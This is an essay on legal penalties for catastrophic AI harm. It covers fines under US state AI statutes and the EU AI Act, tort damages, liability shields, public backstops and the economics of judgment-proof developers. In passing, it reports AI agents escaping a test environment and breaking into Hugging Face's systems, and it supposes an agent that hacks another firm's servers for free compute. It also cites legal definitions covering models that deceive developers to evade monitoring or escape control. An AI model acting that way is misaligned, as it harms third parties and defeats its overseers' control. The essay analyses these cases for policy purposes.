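# Penalties for catastrophic AI harm when the public is expected to cover the loss

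## What penalties are meant to do and how the public comes to bear the loss

A legal penalty is any payment or sanction the law imposes on a company for causing harm or breaking a safety rule. Penalties compensate people the company has harmed and give it a reason to avoid causing harm. Deterrence works only if the company expects to pay. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI and Anthropic), may be hard to deter this way. Some of the accidents that worry legislators could cost more than a developer owns, and governments tend to step in when a disaster is large enough or the company behind it is important enough.

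Long before AI, a company could keep the profits of a risky activity while most of the damage from a bad accident could fall on strangers. Harm to people other than the company and its customers is called external harm, and the company does not count it as a cost unless the law makes it do so. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, gives an AI example in AXRP's 2024 interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. OpenAI sells a product, a customer uses it, and someone who had no part in the sale gets hurt. The product's price did not reflect the risk to that person.

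Customers are better placed than strangers, because they can stop buying. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues from the economics literature that market pressure does part of the work of liability when a product injures its buyers, and does much less when the victims are third parties. One of the paper's examples is a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer has bought anything yet, so there are no sales to lose. (Cristian Trout works for a firm that insures AI risks, and the paper ends up recommending compulsory insurance. This particular point does not depend on that recommendation.)

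### The kinds of penalty

Most of the money at stake would be damages, which a court orders a company to pay to the people it harmed. Ordinary damages are compensatory, meaning that in theory the victim would be indifferent between never being injured and being injured but receiving the money. They come mainly from tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. Tort law has two rules for deciding when a company owes damages. Negligence requires the company to pay only if it was careless, while strict liability requires it to pay for the harm it caused however careful it was. In American law, strict liability applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities, and Weil would like judges to classify training and deploying advanced AI systems as such.

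The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most where nobody knows what adequate care looks like. Weil describes a developer that believes releasing a model now carries a one in a million chance of human extinction, but could wait six months for better tools for inspecting how the model works. Under negligence, a victim of some lesser accident with that model would have to persuade a jury that releasing it on that date was careless, in a field where Weil says even the leading companies did not know how to build safe systems. Under strict liability, the developer would owe damages whether or not the release was careless, so it has its own reason to weigh six months of revenue against the risk. Trout adds that strict rules leave a company less room to argue its way out of paying.

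Several companies may share the blame, for instance when one trains a model, a second adapts it and a third sells the result. According to Weil, most American states then let victims collect the whole award from any one of the responsible companies, which can afterwards seek the others' shares from them. One rich defendant can therefore cover what the poorer ones cannot pay.

Punitive damages come on top of compensation. Judges currently allow them only for malice or recklessness, and the US Constitution limits how large they can be relative to the compensatory award. Weil wants to use them to charge a developer for a disaster that its conduct risked but did not cause. Suppose a system does modest damage in a way that reveals it had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, or about $1 billion at the roughly $10 million that US regulators assign to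 a statistical life. Weil would add this sort of sum to the awards in cases that do reach court. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that this would work, because courts would be guessing at the probabilities and a developer might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in safety research.

Fines penalize breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt. An agency can impose some fines directly (administrative fines), but a public official has to sue for others. Under California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, for example if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. Unlike damages, a fine can penalize a developer before any disaster happens, but the maximum fine usually doesn't depend on how much harm the violation could cause.

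Criminal and personal sanctions can reach individuals. A court can send an executive to prison, and in some industries a regulator can bar a person from senior posts. Unlike the measures above, these sanctions do not depend on how much money the company has left.

### Four ways the public ends up paying

A public backstop is any arrangement or expectation under which the public pays losses that a company caused or cannot bear. Even without a backstop, part of the public can end up paying. If the damage exceeds what the company has, the company goes bankrupt and the victims absorb the rest. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when the damages a court could award exceed everything that anyone can collect from it. For example, when a small oil driller goes bankrupt, its neighbors live with whatever damage its assets do not cover. Trout reports strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take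 less care, based on studies of environmental liability, including one of drilling companies by the economist Judson Boomhower.

To spare victims the loss, a government may provide victim relief, which is public money paid to them rather than to the company that harmed them. Vaccine injury programs do this as standing policy, paying injured people regardless of whether the manufacturer was at fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) discusses such programs as a possible model for AI and warns that state-supported compensation can spread losses across the public while the profits stay private. Governments can also improvise relief. Trout notes that during the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds, though a brief look at the record suggests that the public ultimately gave them little.

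The third way the public can come to bear the loss is through a rescue of the company. A rescue is public support that keeps a failing company running or repays its lenders, and it may or may not protect the owners. Governments rescued banks on a very large scale in the 2008 financial crisis because they feared what the banks' collapse would do to everyone else. Rescues can also take less obvious forms. Trout counts cheap government loans and contracts on generous terms among the ways a state could help an important AI company recover.

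A legislature can also decide beforehand that the public will bear some of the loss. It can set a liability cap (a legal maximum on what a company must pay for an accident) or grant an indemnity (a promise that the state will pay in the company's place). The American nuclear industry has had both under the Price-Anderson Act. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have gone further for AI. According to Quartz (2026), the bill, which OpenAI backed, would have protected a developer from liability for catastrophic harm if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. On that description, a developer that had published the reports would owe nothing for harm caused by mere carelessness. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April 2026 that they thought the bill was unlikely to pass, and Anthropic was backing a rival bill.

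Relief and rescue both cost public money, but they can have quite different effects on the company's decisions beforehand, because those decisions depend on what its owners and lenders expect to lose.

Public relief for victims weakens a company's incentive to prevent accidents when it replaces money the company could have paid, for example because people who accept it give up the right to sue or because the government never bills the company. If the accident has already consumed everything the company owns, relief for the remaining victims makes no difference to the owners, who have lost their whole stake either way. A government that pays victims promptly and then recovers what it can from the company leaves the company's incentive about the same.

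A rescue leaves less room for that kind of separation. Owners who keep their shares lose less than they would have in bankruptcy. Even if the government wipes out the owners and protects only the lenders, the lenders have less reason to charge a reckless company more for its loans, and the owners benefit from the cheaper loans as long as nothing goes wrong. A cap, unlike bankruptcy, lowers the expected loss of a company that is rich enough to pay in full.

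Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Economists developed the idea for insurance, where the insurer bears that part. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, applies it to AI companies that push harm onto users and the wider community while competition discourages precaution. Trout calls it "charity hazard" when the government bears the loss. In each case, people take less care because they expect someone else to bear the loss, so a rescue that nobody foresaw cannot have made anyone careless. It may well lead the next company to expect one, though.

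This does not mean that governments should avoid making commitments. Trout's evidence on the federal program that backs terrorism insurance is mixed. Private firms bought more insurance once the government had said clearly what it would cover, which was one of the aims. But the program charges roughly the same rates whatever the risk, and there is evidence that it made insurers less careful than comparable schemes abroad did.

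### What counts as catastrophic

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out without meaningful human oversight a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft, or escape the control of its developer or user.

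Other states have adopted nearly the same threshold. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's figures, though an earlier version, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, started at 100 people. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition virtually identical to the other two. SB 3444, which has not become law, also used 100 people. Scholars sometimes use a different threshold. Trout's paper, for example, counts any rare, sudden loss above $100 million.

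These thresholds are low compared with the disasters that make penalties fail. A $1 billion loss would equal two years' revenue for the smallest company that California treats as a large frontier developer, and might ruin it, but insurers can cover a loss of that size. Weil puts the largest existing policies at around $10 billion, and Trout thinks no company has more than $20 billion in total cover. So victims can still win compensation in court and receive it after an accident that is catastrophic in the legal sense.

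In larger disasters, damages would exceed the money available to pay them. At the regulators' figure of $10 million a life, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, about nine times the $1.1 trillion that, on Trout's figures, all American property and casualty insurers together hold as surplus. Tort awards for a death tend to be lower, as Weil points out, but not by enough to change the conclusion. The victims' families could still sue, but mostly for money that does not exist, and whatever they did receive would come largely from the public.

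In still larger disasters, courts may stop working, and in the extreme case there is nobody left to sue or to pay. Weil groups all of these as "practically non-compensable" harms. Extinction would also kill the developer's owners, which gives them some reason to be careful, but they would give their own deaths far more weight than those of eight billion other people. A public backstop doesn't help here because governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, as Trout (2024) points out. The four routes therefore matter for disasters that are too large for the company to cover but small enough to leave a functioning state. For anything worse, a penalty can influence the developer only if the law imposes it earlier, either before any accident or after a smaller one.

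Whether a penalty changes a developer's decision depends on how large it is, whether anyone can collect it, and whether the people who decide expect to bear it. A $1 million fine is easy to collect from a company with $500 million in revenue but trivial beside a billion-dollar loss. An award for a million deaths would be large enough, but no one could collect it. Even when a company has the money, the people who decide may not expect to bear the penalty. Trout quotes John Downer, a scholar of catastrophic technologies, on managers who hold their posts for only a few years and answer to quarterly earnings, while the accidents in question may be decades apart. An executive in that position can reasonably expect to have left before the penalty is due, and an owner who counts on a rescue can expect someone else to pay it.

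## What an AI developer can be made to pay today

If a frontier developer's model causes harm, public authorities can fine the developer under new AI statutes in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, and injured people can sue it for damages under much older law. The statutes cap the fines, and the caps in the American states are tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue. Damages are usually uncapped, but courts have hardly begun to decide when an AI developer owes them.

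### Fines in three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. In the copy that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer can owe a fine for any of four failures:

- It does not publish or send a document that the law requires.
- It makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance.
- It does not report a critical safety incident.
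- It does not follow its own frontier AI framework, the document in which it explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

The maximum is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

New York's RAISE Act will use the same four triggers from January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An amendment cut these amounts from $10 million and $30 million to bring the state closer to California, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

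The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copied New York's maximums and added a fifth ground for a penalty, failing to hire an independent auditor each year. The duties to publish a framework and to have an audit don't start until January 2028. From January 2027, a large developer must also file a yearly statement of who owns it and whom to contact. A state agency can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing, or $365,000 for a full year.

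These fines are only for breaking rules, so a developer that files its reports and follows its framework owes nothing under the three statutes even if its model kills thousands of people.

The penalty most closely tied to actual safety is the one for failing to follow the framework, which the developer writes itself. California requires the framework to cover certain topics, such as how the company sets risk thresholds and protects its models from theft, but leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the company. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague commitments, which are harder to break. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The ban on false statements partly limits this, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

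The fines also don't apply to some frontier developers. All three states define a large frontier developer partly by revenue, which must have exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up could use investors' money to train a very powerful model before its revenue reaches that level. California and Illinois would still require it to report critical safety incidents, but their main fines apply only to large developers. New York originally identified large developers by computing power, and Morrison Foerster reports that the amendment replaced that test with the revenue figure.

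A real incident shows how narrow the triggers are. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, counts at least four breaches in all, and notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible. Breaking into another company's computers does not in itself violate SB 53. OpenAI could owe a fine if it had departed from its framework, or if this was a "critical safety incident" and the company failed to report it within 15 days of discovering it. (Illinois allows 72 hours.)

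Most parts of the definition of a critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and the agents reportedly took little more than the answers to a test. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents did that. If they did, and OpenAI had not reported it, California could have collected at most $1 million for the failure to report.

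### Fines in the European Union

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if a provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules for such models, gave the Commission misleading information, ignored a measure the Commission requested or refused access for an evaluation. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can fine them for inadequate precautions as well as for missing paperwork. The Commission has had this power since August 2026, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

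Article 99 sets the fines for AI systems, meaning the products and services that companies build with models. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, a law firm's copy of the penalty rules, gives a maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover for practices the Act bans, such as certain kinds of harmful manipulation. The maximum for most other breaches by companies that supply or use AI systems is €15 million or 3%. National authorities impose most of these fines. They can do so only once the relevant duty applies, which for most high-risk systems is after 2026. The Commission's AI Office handles systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. For these systems, it can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover per day.

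The table compares the maximum penalties with the revenue of two imaginary companies. One has $500 million in revenue, roughly the minimum at which the American fines apply, and the other has $20 billion.

| Law | What it penalizes | Who enforces it | Maximum | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Breach of a reporting duty or of the company's own framework | Attorney general, through a lawsuit | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
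| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | Attorney general, through a lawsuit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| Illinois SB 315 (main duties from January 2028) | The same, plus failure to have an audit | Attorney general, through a lawsuit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
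| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breach of the rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | About 3% | 3% ($600 million) |
| EU AI Act, Article 99, top tier | Banned uses of AI | Mostly national authorities | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher | About 7% | 7% ($1.4 billion) |

The larger company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The American statutes do not explain how to count violations, so an attorney general might find many in one episode, but it would take 200 repeat violations at New York's highest rate to match the $600 million that the Commission could fine the company under Article 101. A fine of that size would get a board's attention. It is still less than the $1 billion in property damage at which a risk counts as catastrophic under the American statutes, and the Commission cannot exceed it even if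 the damage is greater.

### Damages in American courts

The state AI laws still allow ordinary lawsuits. Illinois and California provide that the duties in their laws do not limit rights or remedies under existing law. Illinois and New York also rule out any new right to sue over a violation of the AI statute itself, so an injured person has to rely on general tort law. The statutes may still help in such a suit, because the victim's lawyer could show the jury a safety framework that the developer published and then ignored, as evidence that the company knew what care required.

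To win a negligence claim, a victim has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury the law compensates. Each of these points can be disputed when the claim involves an AI model. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who calls it "unsettled" whether AI companies have a legal responsibility to secure their models against contributing to harm. Few precedents address how careful a developer has to be.

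Courts in many states also refuse to award negligence damages to strangers to the defendant for purely financial loss. If an AI system shut down a payment network for a week, thousands of businesses might lose income without any physical damage, and many of them could recover nothing.

In principle, a product liability claim depends on whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the injury. For an AI model, the dispute would mostly be about its design. Many states require the victim to show that a safer design was feasible, which brings back much of the dispute about what the developer could reasonably have done. Judges also disagree on whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a design claim over a teenager's suicide to go ahead against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. That ruling came early in the case, before any finding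 that the app was defective, and it does not bind other courts.

The rule for abnormally dangerous activities would help victims most, because it imposes strict liability. Many courts take the modern version of the rule from the American Law Institute's summary of tort law. It applies only if the activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Blasting with dynamite is the usual example.

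Porcaro thinks advanced AI belongs in the same category as explosives, because some of the risk remains whatever anyone does. He relies on developers' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that the guardrails will always be imperfect. Under his proposal, juries would not have to decide what reasonable care was, and victims could collect the full amount from either the company hosting the model or the model's user.

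Porcaro concedes that this is no "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally applied the rule to activities that threaten injury and property damage, and stolen data is neither. His main example is also weak, because he describes OpenAI as having tested an advanced model with few safeguards, which sounds like ordinary carelessness. If better safeguards would have removed the risk, that supports a negligence claim, whereas strict liability requires evidence about the risk that would have remained even with those safeguards.

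The rule fits the worst disasters better than it fits the Hugging Face breach. An engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid would cause physical harm on any definition, and a small probability can be a highly significant risk if enough people would die. The condition that the activity not be in common use might be harder to meet, since a developer would point out how many people use chatbots every day. The victims would describe the activity more narrowly, for instance as running agents with advanced hacking skills. As of July 2026, Porcaro was still waiting for someone to try the argument in court. He also suggests that state legislatures could adopt the rule.

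### Who caused the harm?

Strict liability removes the argument about care, but a victim still has to prove causation. If someone used a model's advice to make and release a pathogen, the victims' families would have to show that the attack would probably not have happened without the model. That is difficult if the attacker could have found the same instructions in a library or had consulted several companies' models. The developer would also argue that it isn't responsible for someone else's deliberate crime. Courts tend to reject that argument when the crime was foreseeable, and the AI statutes could help a good deal in proving that it was, because they require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A company that had tested its model for help with biological weapons could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable.

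Autonomous agents can also make it harder to establish who is responsible for harm. A business might tell an agent to cut its computing costs, and the agent might break into another firm's servers to get free computing power. The developer would blame the business's instructions and the permissions it gave the agent, and the business would blame the model. Eastland points out that all of these shape what an agent does. New York's statute expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible.

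The *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, would make a business that deploys an AI system liable as if it were the developer if the business had substantially changed the product, or if it had intentionally misused the product contrary to the warranty and that misuse had caused the harm. On the facts above, the business did neither, so the developer could not use this rule to shift liability to the business.

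Causation is easiest to prove when a developer's own agents cause harm during its own tests, as in the Hugging Face case, because no customer was involved. Even then, someone has to trace the attack. Porcaro notes that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its agents were behind the breach.

### Europe's new product liability rules

EU legislation has settled some questions that American courts have left open. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 defines software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The manufacturer of a defective product owes compensation even if it was not careless. Manufacturers of defective components are liable too, and they can include the developer of a model inside another company's app.

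The directive also makes causation easier to prove. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. When a defect and a third party's actions together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. The previous directive allowed member states to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more, but the new one does not.

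It covers fewer kinds of harm than these rules might suggest. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not have claimed for its breach, because it is a company. Businesses that lost income in a large cyberattack would also have to claim under other national laws.

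Two defenses matter particularly for frontier developers. A manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service, so a model that escapes from internal testing may fall outside the directive. In most member states, a manufacturer is also not liable if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer could try this defense for a dangerous behavior that nobody yet knew how to test for. Strict liability is attractive for AI partly because it would make developers pay for risks nobody understood, and this defense undermines that advantage.

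### The dispute over liability shields

A liability shield goes further than a cap because it removes a developer's duty to pay for some kinds of harm. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, would have done this for "critical harms" that a developer had not caused intentionally or recklessly. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and OpenAI, which had mostly been defending itself against restrictive bills, changed its approach by supporting this one.

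To qualify, a developer had to publish safety documents or, according to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* record, agree to be bound by the EU's safety and security rules.

The best argument for such a bill is that it offers companies protection from lawsuits in exchange for openness. A developer that faces unlimited damages under unsettled law has a reason to write down as little as possible about the risks it has found, since its documents could be used against it. Protection might make it more candid. Releasing a useful model also benefits many people who pay the developer nothing, so a company that is liable for all of the harm but receives only part of the benefit may withhold models that would do more good than harm.

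These arguments would support some protection for companies that take good precautions. SB 3444 would have protected any developer that published the required documents, even if it could have adopted a better protocol at little cost. After publishing them, a developer could not have reduced what it might owe for critical harms by spending more on safety, unless it was close to recklessness.

On May 22, 2026, the state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee, where bills go when they miss a deadline. The legislature instead passed SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. The Daily Herald reports that the House passed it unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. SB 315's largest fine was $3 million and it gave victims no new right to sue, which makes the companies' support easier to understand.

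In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and should not get one. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* quotes him explaining, "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". *Scott Bessent* (Pringle, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports a television interview in which he said companies were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a shield, and that this was good business for them but bad for the public.

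It is not clear that the companies had asked for that. Days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. According to FedScoop, his plan included a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations while companies worked toward voluntary standards. The waiver was presumably from antitrust law, which competitors risk breaking if they agree to slow down together. It would not excuse a company from paying people its model had hurt. OpenAI did support a bill that would have done so, SB 3444.

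Bessent's example of human extinction also works against his argument, because nobody would be left to sue, and the case for liability is stronger for smaller harms. According to an October 2026 commentary for insurers on Mondaq, some people in government and the industry oppose a liability shield because they think exposure to lawsuits makes developers manage their risks.

Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new safety rules, according to Eastland. But the legal experts she consulted doubt that current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what an AI agent does. If the government relied on liability alone, it would depend on doctrines that no court has yet applied to a catastrophe of this kind.

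Some senators want to strengthen the law. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, members of both parties argued for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. They thought this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability would be the larger change, since the state fines fall only on companies.

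Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, a critical account, describes a power to block a model that poses an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could request an order to block a model, and only federal judges in the District of Columbia could grant it. Independent evaluators, possibly paid by AI companies, would judge whether the conditions were met.

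An order to stop could cost a developer far more than the state fines. If the blocked model brought in all of the company's $20 billion annual revenue, each day offline would cost about $55 million in sales, 18 times the largest fine in New York or Illinois. But the conditions for such an order are narrow. Truthout's account does not mention compensation for victims.

A federal law could also weaken the state ones, because Congress can override both state statutes and state tort law. SB 53 itself provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. A large developer would gain much more from a federal clause blocking tort suits than from relief from the fines, because damages are the only American penalty described above that grows with the harm. According to the Mondaq commentary, none of the competing proposals in Congress is likely to advance soon.

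The federal government has threatened AI developers without naming a penalty. On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Eastland calls the consequences for companies that don't comply "unspecified".

Public reports through mid-October 2026 show no fine under any of these AI statutes, and no court award, against a frontier developer for a catastrophic-risk failure. The laws are new, and two of the three American ones are not yet fully in effect. Developers have paid large sums for other reasons. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. American copyright law lets a court award damages within a set range for each infringed work without proof of the author's loss, so a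 company that copied hundreds of thousands of books could estimate what losing would cost. No comparable rule sets damages for exposing strangers to a dangerous model.

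## How limited assets weaken the threat of liability

Damages grow with the harm, unlike the fines in the American AI statutes, but a company can't pay more than it has. Economists use a simple model to work out how this limit affects safety spending.

Suppose a company spends x dollars a year on safety. The chance of a disaster in that year is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. A disaster does harm worth H. Safety spending and disasters both cost society something, so the best amount of spending is the one that makes this total as low as possible:

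x + p(x)H

A company that had to pay for all the harm would face the same total, and would choose the same spending. But most companies could not pay for a large enough disaster. Collectable assets, or A, are what victims or the state could actually obtain from the company afterwards. Whatever a court awards, the company can't lose more than A in damages, so it looks for the lowest value of:

x + p(x)min(H, A)

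Here min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. Society gains from more safety spending until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm. If A is a tenth of H, the company stops spending when its last dollar still prevents ten dollars of expected harm, because it would have paid for only one of those ten dollars.

### A worked example

Suppose a frontier developer has $100 billion in collectable assets, and its system could cause a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. The developer can adopt one of two safety programs or neither. The cost to society is the price of the program plus the expected harm, while the cost to the developer is the price plus the damages it expects to pay.

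| Safety program | Yearly price | Yearly chance of disaster | Cost to society | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $10 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Basic | $0.4 billion | 0.5% | $5.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Full | $2 billion | 0.1% | $3 billion | $2.1 billion |

The full program is best for society, but the basic one is best for the company. The full program costs $1.6 billion a year more and cuts the risk by a further 0.4 percentage points. That prevents $4 billion of expected harm but reduces the company's own expected losses by only 0.4% of $100 billion, or $400 million.

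The company would choose the full program only if it stood to lose at least $400 billion, since 0.4% of $400 billion is the $1.6 billion that the full program costs. If it stood to lose less than $80 billion, it would not pay for even the basic program. A court could raise the award from $1 trillion to $10 trillion without changing any of the company's figures.

The company's managers also have to believe the probabilities. If they think every risk in the table is half its true size, they will choose no program, just as they would if the company had half the assets.

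### Why a bigger penalty does not always make up for a small chance of paying

In the example, the company pays after every disaster. A real developer might escape liability because nobody can prove that its model caused the harm, or because a court blames the customer. In *Crime and punishment*, the standard analysis of uncertain punishment, the economist Gary Becker (1968) treated the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment as separate choices for a government. A government can therefore make up for a low chance of punishment by making the punishment larger.

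If q is the chance that the company has to pay after a disaster, and F is the penalty, the company now looks for the lowest value of:

x + p(x)q min(F, A)

Setting the penalty F at the harm H divided by q, the chance of having to pay, restores the right incentive as long as the company can afford the penalty. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm and the company has $100 billion. If it has an even chance of having to pay, the penalty needs to be $20 billion. The company can afford that, so it expects to pay $10 billion per accident, the full harm. If the chance is one in 20, the penalty needs to be $200 billion. The company can lose only its $100 billion, so it expects to pay $5 billion per accident, half the harm.

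For a $1 trillion disaster, the company can't afford even the ordinary award, so a larger award wouldn't change what it pays. If it has a 50% chance of escaping liability, its expected annual cost is $0.5 billion with no safety program, $0.65 billion with the basic program and $2.05 billion with the full program, so it adopts neither. It drops the basic program once its chance of having to pay falls below 80%.

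Economists have often used the same terms for defendants who escape liability and defendants who can't pay. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the two cases. The distinction matters because heavier penalties can help with defendants who escape liability, but not with those who have run out of money.

### Negligence and strict liability

The standard formal analysis of this problem is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell points out that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. He shows that under strict liability, companies with very few assets take no care at all. Companies with more assets take more care, but still too little unless they could pay for the whole harm.

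Negligence works better than strict liability in his model. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the care the law requires owes nothing after an accident, while under strict liability the same precautions only reduce the chance that it has to pay. A company may therefore find it worthwhile to meet a negligence standard even though its assets are smaller than the harm.

Suppose a court would treat anything less than the full program as careless. Under negligence, the developer would then compare $2 billion for the full program with $0.4 billion for the basic one plus a 0.5% chance of losing all its assets. It would choose the full program if it had at least $320 billion, compared with $400 billion under strict liability. The developer in the example has only $100 billion, so neither rule would lead it to choose the full program.

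Shavell's result assumes that courts know the right amount of care, which is doubtful for AI. If a jury accepted the basic program as reasonable, liability would give a developer no reason to go further, even if it had $10 trillion. Strict liability would lead a company that rich to choose the full program. A modest standard has an advantage with poorer companies. A developer with $50 billion would choose no program under strict liability, but it would pay $0.4 billion for the basic program if that removed an expected loss of $0.5 billion a year.

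Limited assets also affect whether a company takes up a dangerous activity in the first place. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The same can happen with an AI system. Suppose the system in the example brings the developer $2 billion a year before safety costs and is worth nothing to anyone else. Running it costs society $3 billion a year even with the full program, so it shouldn't run. The developer expects a cost of only $0.9 billion, so it runs the system with the basic program and leaves society $3.4 billion a year worse off. (If the system had large benefits for people who paid nothing for it, running it might still be worthwhile.)

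A negligence rule doesn't correct this mistake, because a developer that met the standard of care would pay nothing for the disasters that still happened and could run the system as much as it liked.

A company in this position also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. With the basic program, a fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $5 billion a year, and $4.5 billion would pay for losses that the company would never have borne. Shavell shows that a company that cares only about its average costs would buy no cover. This is one reason economists have studied compulsory insurance.

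### Can limited assets make a company too careful?

Shavell treats care as effort, like paying attention while driving, which doesn't reduce the money victims could collect. But most of a developer's safety work costs money. Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) shows that when care costs money, a company that might go bankrupt can take too much care under strict liability, as well as too little.

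Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple version of the argument. If an accident would take all of a company's assets, A, then each dollar spent on safety is a dollar that victims can't collect later. A company that spends x on safety has an accident with probability p(x), and would then have lost that dollar anyway, so spending it costs the owners only 1 − p(x) dollars on average. The company's total expected cost is x + p(x)(A − x). The discount on safety spending can be large enough to outweigh the weaker incentive that comes from A being smaller than the harm, H.

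For example, suppose a company has $100 million and a 50% chance of an accident that would do $100 million of harm. A $10 million device would reduce the chance to 41%, preventing $9 million of expected harm, which is less than the device costs. The owners would still buy it. Without the device, they expect to lose $50 million. With it, they spend $10 million and have a 41% chance of losing the remaining $90 million, for a total expected loss of $46.9 million.

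However, the discount is only as large as the chance of disaster, which was very high in that example. The frontier developer's yearly risk is 1% or less, so paying for safety out of its collectable assets lowers the real cost of either program by just $2 million, and the developer still chooses the basic one. Miceli and Segerson also find that companies take excessive care only within a certain range of wealth, and that those below that range still take too little.

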